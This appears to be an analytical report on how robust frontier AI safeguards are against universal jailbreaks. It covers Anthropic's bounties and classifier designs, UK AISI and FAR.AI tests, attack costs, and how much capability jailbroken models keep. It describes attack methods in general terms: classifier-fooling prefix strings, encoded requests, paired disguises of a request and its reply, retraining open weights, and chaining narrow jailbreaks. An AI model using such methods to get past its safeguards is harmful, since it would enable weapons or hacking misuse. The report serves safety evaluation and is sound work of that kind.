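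The refusal rate limits how high or low the best attack's success rate can be. Let R be the refusal rate and k the number of attacks, with each attack tried once on every question. The share of prompts that the model answers, 1 − R, is then the average success rate of the k attacks. The best attack's success rate is at least this average and at most k times the average, which happens when all the other attacks fail. It therefore lies between 1 − R and either k(1 − R) or 100%, whichever is smaller.

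With 50 attacks and a refusal rate of 98%, the best attack could succeed on anything from 2% to 100% of the questions. A refusal rate below 25% would guarantee that at least one attack passes the 75% mark. Only a refusal rate above 98.5% would, by itself, rule out such an attack.

Testing more attacks makes it more likely that a universal jailbreak is among them, but also makes it harder to detect from the average refusal rate. In a test with 500 attacks, one that works on three-quarters of the questions lowers the refusal rate by only 0.15 percentage points, so the rate would have to exceed 99.85% to rule out such an attack. Publishing the success rate of each attack, or at least of the most successful one, next to the average would fix this.

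OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against the attacks in the test. OpenAI also generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra, which is a useful check that Astra has learned more than a list of familiar attacks. But an average refusal rate can't show whether the remaining 8.5% comes from many narrow jailbreaks or from a few that work almost every time, and the two problems need different repairs.

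OpenAI also uses a stricter measure than either in its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If a model had a 98% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others, it would pass only 49% of the time with 35 attempts and 13% of the time with 100. Each successful attempt can use a different trick, so a model may do poorly on this test and still have no universal jailbreak.

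Refusal rates remain useful for two purposes. Most people who ask a dangerous question don't use a jailbreak, and the refusal rate on plain requests measures how often the model refuses them. The rate is also easy to compute for every new version, so a developer can catch a sudden loss of refusals like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither purpose requires the rate to measure how well the model resists an attacker who has found a reliable jailbreak.

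### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over most of these layers. People can run the model on their own computers without classifier guards or the risk of an account ban, and they can retrain it to stop refusing. Retraining works like a universal jailbreak that never expires, because the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. In the earlier formula for the share of days on which a public jailbreak works, D has no limit, so the share approaches 100%.

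A search for universal jailbreaks therefore does little to show whether such a release is safe. The developer has to ask how dangerous the model would be if it refused nothing. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It trained a version of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured that version's capabilities. Even that version did not reach the High threshold, so OpenAI could publish the weights without relying on safeguards that a user might remove.

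The test covers only the retraining methods that OpenAI thought of, using the tools of the time. A year later, someone with better data or methods might get more capability out of the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw. If the test shows that a model clearly exceeds the threshold, no safeguard that depends on refusals would be enough.

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Filtering therefore works better against a novice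 who doesn't know what to look for than against someone who already has the relevant papers. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a much stronger one might work out some of what its developer removed.

The Chinese developer Moonshot likewise removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This protection doesn't depend on a guard that users can switch off. But general programming skill also helps with hacking, and a developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

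## How hard is it to find a universal jailbreak?

The difficulty depends mainly on how much a company has invested in its safeguards and whether they cover the subject of the request. In tests from 2025 and 2026, an expert jailbroke one leading model in about ten minutes, and an automated search of another found universal jailbreaks for about $58 each in usage fees. On better-defended models, successful searches took about six to 100 hours, and some large searches found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

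### Anthropic's invited red teamers

Anthropic first offered a bounty for attacks on its prototype guards. From 800 applicants, it invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active. Some of Anthropic's documents give the figure as 405 and others as 183, but both describe the same test. Over two months, the participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons.

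Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours some participants reported. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant, although people may have overstated their hours. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours", a cautious figure near the low end of that interval.

No report contained passing answers to all ten questions. Even when Sharma and colleagues pooled each person's best answers, nobody got more than six as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

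One report did seem to pass on every question. A software error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after a guard flagged its reply, so Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a failure of the guards. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Anthropic later said in its May 2025 safeguards report that it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

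To find out which safeguards stopped the attacks, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against several versions of the system. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and one with refusal training alone did so 14% of the time. Adding a guard on requests cut this to 2%, and adding one on replies cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training did very little against people trying to get around it. The rate without safeguards was low, probably because red teamers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

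The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built guards against questions about chemical weapons that needed less computing power. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, these guards reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

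### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model with guards against questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, entrants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and 339 people got past the first of eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two days, after each had worked for at least 33 hours, and for 50 hours on average.

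The 50-hour average covers only the entrants who succeeded. Including unsuccessful work, entrants spent about 925 hours for each complete pass, and 3,700 hours for the one jailbreak that Anthropic judged clearly universal. Attackers can't know in advance whether they will be among the 1% who succeed, so 50 hours underestimates the time a typical attacker should expect to spend.

But 925 hours may overstate how long a determined attacker would need. The average entrant spent about 11 hours on the challenge, far less than any of the four who passed. All four finished shortly before the deadline, so more people might have succeeded if the challenge had lasted another week.

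Anthropic left the guards unchanged during the challenge so that participants could concentrate on one target. In normal operation, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the guards and update the guards once it understood an attack.

### The guards that Anthropic released

Neither test used the guards that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Those guards were smaller models and were meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust than the earlier results implied.

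Before the release, Anthropic tested the new guards on old attacks. They blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. But the bounty hunters had written their prompts to beat different guards, and someone who attacks the new ones directly can adapt to them.

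*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, describes 695,000 attempts by red teamers against guards of the same general design, with one for requests and another for replies. Four attacks obtained passing answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each, about half the average in the public challenge. The difference fits Anthropic's warning about the smaller guards, although red teamers had also had more time to learn how to attack such systems.

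### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most successful attacks on the old design exploited the fact that each guard judged only its own side of the conversation. An attacker could disguise a request as harmless and have the model disguise its reply so that only someone who had read the request could understand it.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a guard that reads the reply together with the request. This needed 50% more computing than the old pair of guards, so they divided the work into two stages:

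1. A probe screens every exchange. It is a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model as the model writes. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score passes a limit, a separate classifier reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

The first-stage probe can have a high false-alarm rate because it only passes exchanges on for a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05%. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

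Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs, including the old one. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that passed all eight questions | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
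| Old design: separate guards for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | 0.5 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design, which starts with a probe, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. This is limited evidence of an improvement, because the old design received 3.5 times as many attempts. The old design had four complete passes, or about one in every 174,000 attempts. If the final design were no better, the 198,000 attempts against it would produce 1.1 complete passes on average, and none about 32% of the time.

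The high-risk attacks are somewhat better evidence. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 of them, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent and ignore that Anthropic replaced four of the eight bounty questions and raised the top reward before testing the two-stage designs. The bounty result alone doesn't establish that the final design is stronger, but it probably is, because combining a probe with a classifier also did best in automated tests on about 7,000 earlier exchanges with red teamers.

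A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that exist. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the design that puts a small classifier first, nearly three times as many as on the final design, and found no universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks and succeeded against two leading systems.

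The reductions in computing and in refusals of harmless requests are much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the guards it described in early 2025. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But most of that fall came before the final design. The version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

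### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI uses a small team of specialists, rather than a crowd, to measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model comply with a high share of harmful requests.

In two tests on biological misuse, AISI compared leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well.

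These two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and applied a public weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. This difference may matter more for a novice than the 40-fold increase in time. A novice can copy a public jailbreak, but AISI expects that inventing one like the second would take them far longer than seven hours. AISI does not name the two systems or say whether the same company made them, so the increase doesn't show how quickly any one company's safeguards improved.

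The subject of a harmful request can affect how long a jailbreak takes almost as much as the model does. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's team, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers had built extra protection for a narrow set of biological requests and left the rest to weaker safeguards. Davies also says the newest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours.

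More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against requests for help with hacking. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that took the model several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

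Six hours is close to the time AISI needed for biology on the better-protected system in 2025, and much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for other subjects. This suggests that OpenAI had extended serious safeguards from biology to hacking. The comparison is rough because the models, requests and attackers' tools all differed. The titles of AISI's blog posts from September and October 2026 do not mention a similar test of any newer model.

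### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI used the same method on every model, which makes its results easier to compare. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from known components and 500 that an experienced red teamer built by hand. The red teamer drew on knowledge of what tends to work but did not target any particular model.

Each attack had to pass three rounds in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

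1. Timm and colleagues tried the attack on eight requests in each subject. It went forward in any subject where it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests in that subject, and it again had to succeed on at least half.
3. They tried it on all 72 requests in the subject. If it succeeded on at least 75%, they counted it as a universal jailbreak.

Half of the requests were technical questions that experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. An answer counted only if automated graders found that it complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained enough harmful detail.

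| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red teamer mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more successfully, and found no new kind of weakness.

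Even the weaker models resisted universal jailbreaks well in biology. The random search found none for any of the four models, and the hand-built attacks produced none for Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The large totals for Grok 4.5 therefore come entirely from the other four subjects, where the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was between $102 and $206.

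Grading errors may make the biology results look better than they should. When people checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the automated graders had counted 2.3% of the harmless responses as successful jailbreaks but had missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The errors are probably less common for the strongest attacks, since hundreds of attacks passed in other subjects. But an attack that barely reaches a true success rate of 75% could easily go uncounted.

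### Why "none found" gives only a minimum cost

Timm and colleagues could not calculate an average cost for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because no search succeeded. They instead estimated how common universal jailbreaks could be, given that the test found none.

Let r be the share of possible attacks that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n randomly chosen attacks include none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

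If a fraction r of possible attacks succeed, the chance that n attacks chosen at random all fail is about 5% when r is 3/n. So if n attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that r is no more than about 3/n. For 1,000 attacks, that is 0.3%, or one attack in 334. Someone choosing attacks at random would then have to try at least 334 on average, and possibly far more. Timm and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate their minimum of $14,200.

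The minimum depends on the size of the test, so it can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same minimum in all five subjects, and so do Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. If Timm and colleagues had tried twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled without any change to the models.

If the 1,000 attacks were a fair sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations, a share of 0.3% could mean about 300,000 untried universal jailbreaks.

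The $14,200 minimum applies only to an attacker who searches in this way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, though they describe these methods as particularly effective against the most robust models. An attacker who uses one might spend less, or might jailbreak a model that random search never would.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any subject, including hacking, a few months after AISI had found one for hacking in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, or a specialist who can respond to the model's answers may find jailbreaks that 1,500 fixed attacks miss.

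### What hours and dollars measure

The time it takes to find a jailbreak depends on who is looking and what tools and feedback they have. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Comparing AISI's seven hours with the 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge doesn't show how much harder one system was to break than the other, because AISI's experts had years of practice and the two tests used different questions and pass marks.

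Human hours are also becoming a less reliable measure of difficulty as programs take over the search, as in AISI's automated attack of February 2026. An attacker with a similar program would need little working time but a lot of computing, so counting only human hours would make the model look easier to break than it is for someone without such a program.

Dollars are easier to compare between models, but FAR.AI's estimates include only the price of using the model, not the labour of building the attack tools, which would be the main expense for someone starting from nothing. They also assume an efficient attacker, who tries each attack on eight requests and runs a full test only if it looks promising. Without that first check, the estimated cost of jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro for hacking rises from $581 to about $6,200. Such choices change the estimates but not the ranking of the models.

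Neither measure includes the risk of getting caught. Testing 334 attacks on eight requests each means sending about 2,700 dangerous requests. A well-defended model would block nearly all of them, so a developer that monitors its users would have many chances to close the attacker's account. Both measures also apply only to whoever finds a jailbreak first, since others can copy it once it is public.

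Finally, an attacker could spend 50 hours finding a jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question and still end up with instructions that don't work. AISI notes that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it, and Timm and colleagues did not check accuracy either.

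## Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

How much ability a jailbroken model keeps depends on the attack and the model. In 2025 tests, many jailbreaks made a model's answers much worse. By May 2026, the strongest known attack reduced Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on science questions by only about 2%. Anthropic's standard covers jailbreaks that are both universal and effective, so a universal jailbreak that damages the answers is less of a concern.

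In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counted the lower quality of jailbroken answers as a further reduction in risk on days when a public universal jailbreak worked. It also cited the lower quality as reassurance about attackers who need help only briefly, whom it had left out of its main analysis. But it admitted in a footnote that it often couldn't tell whether the drop in quality was large enough to stop a jailbreak from counting as highly effective.

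### What Anthropic measured in 2025

Anthropic's main evidence came from its public challenge on chemical weapons. Anthropic compared the passing answers that entrants obtained with answers from a helpful-only model, using rubrics that count relevant details.

| Question | Passing score | Average jailbroken answer | Average helpful-only answer | Jailbroken score as a share of helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
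| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

Over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only answers 7.0, a loss of about 31%. But on six questions, the jailbroken average was within 0.2 points of the passing score. Anthropic thinks this is largely because entrants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. The table therefore mostly reflects where Anthropic set the passing scores. If it had required 7 points on the fifth question instead of 5, the passing answers would have averaged at least 7 and the loss on that question would have looked much smaller, although fewer people might have passed.

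Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but on the second question they were lower than the jailbroken scores. The pass mark for that question was close to the helpful-only average, and Anthropic left failed answers out of the jailbroken average while keeping weak answers in the helpful-only one. That choice favours the jailbreaks on every question, so the table could also understate the loss of ability. The table can't show how good a jailbroken answer could be, because the entrants had no reason to improve an answer that had already passed.

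Anthropic's trial with 24 novices is better evidence, because the participants were trying to write the best possible plan for obtaining a virus. Those with a jailbroken model did no better than those with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them three days instead of two to make up for technical problems. Anthropic also confirmed that they could get relevant answers about virology with the jailbreak, so refusals alone probably don't explain the result. However, the trial tested only one jailbreak, developed by an expert red teamer, and participants had to apply it through an extra tool that may have slowed them down.

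Later results varied more. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, while others did less damage. Anthropic called this variation "concerning" because it suggested that attackers could probably find methods that preserved even more of the model's ability.

### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the loss of ability without judging whether instructions for a weapon would work. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusal training and reworded the problems to mention things like bombs so that it would refuse them. They kept only problems that the model could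 still solve when the wording mentioned unicorns instead of bombs, to make sure the strange wording wasn't causing the errors.

They defined the jailbreak tax as

tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging of the eight attacks, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, had a tax of 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers cost the model very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest tax was 26%.

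How often an attack got past the refusals did not predict its jailbreak tax. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion, which suggested that jailbreaks would not become more useful as models improved. But a few attacks already barely reduce a model's abilities, and an attacker can choose those.

### More capable models lose less

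A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the loss shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty or from expert red teamers, including those at UK AISI and CAISI. Of the 28, 19 disguised the text with a code.

Zhu and colleagues used harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests: GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP (a weapons-related set), the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and two sets on laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Both with and without a jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as an attacker would. They tested Opus 4.6 again with its reasoning set to maximum effort.

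The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent without a jailbreak, followed by its average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
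| VCT | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| Protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Average relative loss | 33.1% | 24% | 19% | 12% | 11% | 7.7% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points across five tests, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.1. Two-thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning questions, and it lost an average of 2.9 points on the other four tests.

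The jailbroken model's absolute score matters more for safety than the percentage it loses. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Anthropic already puts its stronger safeguards on Sonnet 4.5, so even a jailbreak that reduced Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5's level would leave the attacker with a model as capable as one Anthropic thinks it should guard.

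Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined from three of the models, accuracy correlated strongly with decoding the question correctly (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. An old jailbreak can therefore become useful again when used on a more capable model. In 2025, Anthropic removed some jailbreaks from its automated tests because they were too complicated for even a helpful-only model to answer, but a later model might be able to answer them.

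This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. Their most damaging attacks used a second model to rewrite the request, which can drop or change details and make the request hard for any model to answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes that preserve the question, so a model that can decode it has all the information it needs to answer.

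### The attacks that get past the guards

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current guards, so the average loss of ability across all 28 is weak evidence of how much ability a model loses when an attacker succeeds. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests and counted how often the latest classifier failed to block the exchange.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that UK AISI reported in February 2026, evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time on the three guarded models. It reduced each model's accuracy by less than 5%, and that of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%. The next best attack evaded the classifier up to 84% of the time and lowered accuracy by 10–14%. Some complicated codes evaded it 52–92% of the time, but the models lost roughly a third of their ability.

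Boundary Point Jailbreaking probably does so little damage to a model's abilities because it leaves the question unchanged. A program searches for a string of text that misleads the classifier and puts that string in front of the request, and the model can apparently ignore it. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 of these strings and found no sign that those better at fooling the classifier did more damage to the answers (r = −0.07, P = 0.43). Defenders therefore can't count on stronger guards to force attackers into methods that make the answers worse, at least for this attack.

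### Where jailbreaks still do damage

Jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's reasoning more than its recall. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where thinking before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because it comes from only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

The loss was much larger when the model had to carry out a project by itself. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered the score far more here than on single questions.

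These results probably overstate the protection that guards would get from long tasks. The researchers adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, whereas a serious attacker would design one for long tasks. The researchers think Boundary Point Jailbreaking did badly because its text interfered with the task instructions, which an attacker could fix. However, the model kept switching from the codes to plain text that a real monitor could have blocked, so some of these attacks would have failed outright.

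The multiple-choice tests have the opposite weakness, because a model can guess. On WMDP, which has four options per question, guessing scores about 25%. Measured from that level rather than from zero, Haiku 4.5 lost 47% of its ability instead of 33%, but Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still lost only about 3%. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing a full procedure. All the questions were harmless, so Zhu and colleagues had to assume that the results carry over to dangerous requests. They tested only Claude models but expect similar trends in other companies' models.

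### What is left of Anthropic's argument

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote three times that jailbreaks appear to degrade the model's abilities, each time "based on limited testing we've done". The degradation it described ranged from "sometimes substantially" to "often very significantly". Anthropic used this claim to reassure readers about short periods of help, as it had in 2025, and also about attackers who find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret.

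The main model in that report was Opus 4.6. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues tested the same model and advised developers not to rely on degradation in their safety cases. They recommended measuring the loss of ability for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before assuming that a jailbroken model gives less help.

Small losses in accuracy can still matter on a long project. Suppose an unjailbroken model answers 99% of an attacker's questions correctly, its errors are independent, and a jailbreak reduces its accuracy by the same proportion on every question.

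| Loss from the jailbreak | All 5 answers correct | All 40 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 67% |
| 2% | 86% | 30% |
| 7.7% | 64% | 2.7% |
| 33.1% | 13% | Almost 0% |

Degradation therefore gives much less protection when an attacker needs only a few answers, which is one of the cases where Anthropic relied on it. Even on the long project, the attacker could catch some errors by asking each question several times and comparing the answers.

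If a successful jailbreak leaves the model's abilities almost intact, Anthropic has to rely more on its other defences. Its guards can still make jailbreaks hard to find, and it can still repair the guards when someone finds one. The distinction between a universal jailbreak and a highly effective one also becomes less useful, because more universal jailbreaks will be highly effective.

Anthropic does not seem to have changed its argument much since then. In his thezvi post on the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz wrote that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports, and he mentions no new evidence in it about the quality of jailbroken answers.

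## Can an attacker do serious harm without a universal jailbreak?

An attacker can probably do serious harm without a universal jailbreak, especially if they are a specialist or are hacking rather than making a biological weapon. They might get a complete plan in one session, use a narrow jailbreak for the one step that matters, combine several narrow jailbreaks, or split a dangerous task into questions that look harmless. Splitting is the most serious problem for developers who concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because it may not require a jailbreak.

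### A plan made in one session

Anthropic's case for its safeguards assumes that attackers need help for weeks or months. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it is less confident in the safeguards if an attacker can get enough help in a single session. It says they would still reduce the risk because they are meant to block every dangerous use, however brief, and because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. The second reason is now much weaker, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best jailbreak barely worsens Claude Opus 4.6's answers.

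An attacker who wants a whole plan in a day still has to ask many questions, so a universal jailbreak would be the best tool. The possibility of one-day attacks is a stronger objection to Anthropic's reliance on quick repairs. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 90 days on average and works for one day. The gaps would ruin a project that needs advice every few days, but someone who needs only one day of access could wait for the next jailbreak, which would take about 90 days on average.

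How much a short session helps depends on how good the resulting plan is. The same Risk Report describes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. In the later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, nobody wrote a complete procedure.

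These trials support Anthropic's view that a single session is not enough, at least for the models tested. But this protection comes from the models' mistakes rather than from the safeguards, and people using Mythos Preview already made fewer critical errors than those using the older model.

### One answer that is hard to get elsewhere

A trained microbiologist might be able to do every step of a project except one. If textbooks don't explain that step, a narrow jailbreak that gets the right answer could be as useful to them as a universal one.

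Narrow jailbreaks are much easier to find than universal ones. In Anthropic's public challenge, about 85 times as many people got past the first question as passed all eight. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. But some information about weapons is available in any library, so a narrow jailbreak is dangerous only if the answer is both important to the attacker's project and hard to find elsewhere.

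The answer an attacker lacks may also be harder to get than the average one. Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 safeguards report that the safeguards might be more or less robust than its tests suggested, depending on which questions an attacker needs answered. A search for universal jailbreaks doesn't show how hard those particular answers are to get. To find out, developers would have to ask experts which answers are the bottlenecks, then measure how long it takes to get each one.

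Developers can reply that an amateur needs many answers and may not know which ones. This argument is convincing for amateurs, but not for specialists. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to give well-resourced teams substantial help with novel weapons. The company had not extended its safeguards to everything such a team might ask, because doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. An expert could therefore get some help with such weapons without a jailbreak.

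By September, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It had given Claude Fable 5 much broader restrictions on biology, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains.

### Combining several narrow jailbreaks

An attacker could also collect jailbreaks that each work on some questions and try them in turn. Suppose each works on a random fifth of the questions in a subject, independently of the others. With k jailbreaks, the share of questions that at least one works on is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

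| Jailbreaks | Share of questions answered | All 5 needed answers obtained | All 40 needed answers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 57% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 63% |

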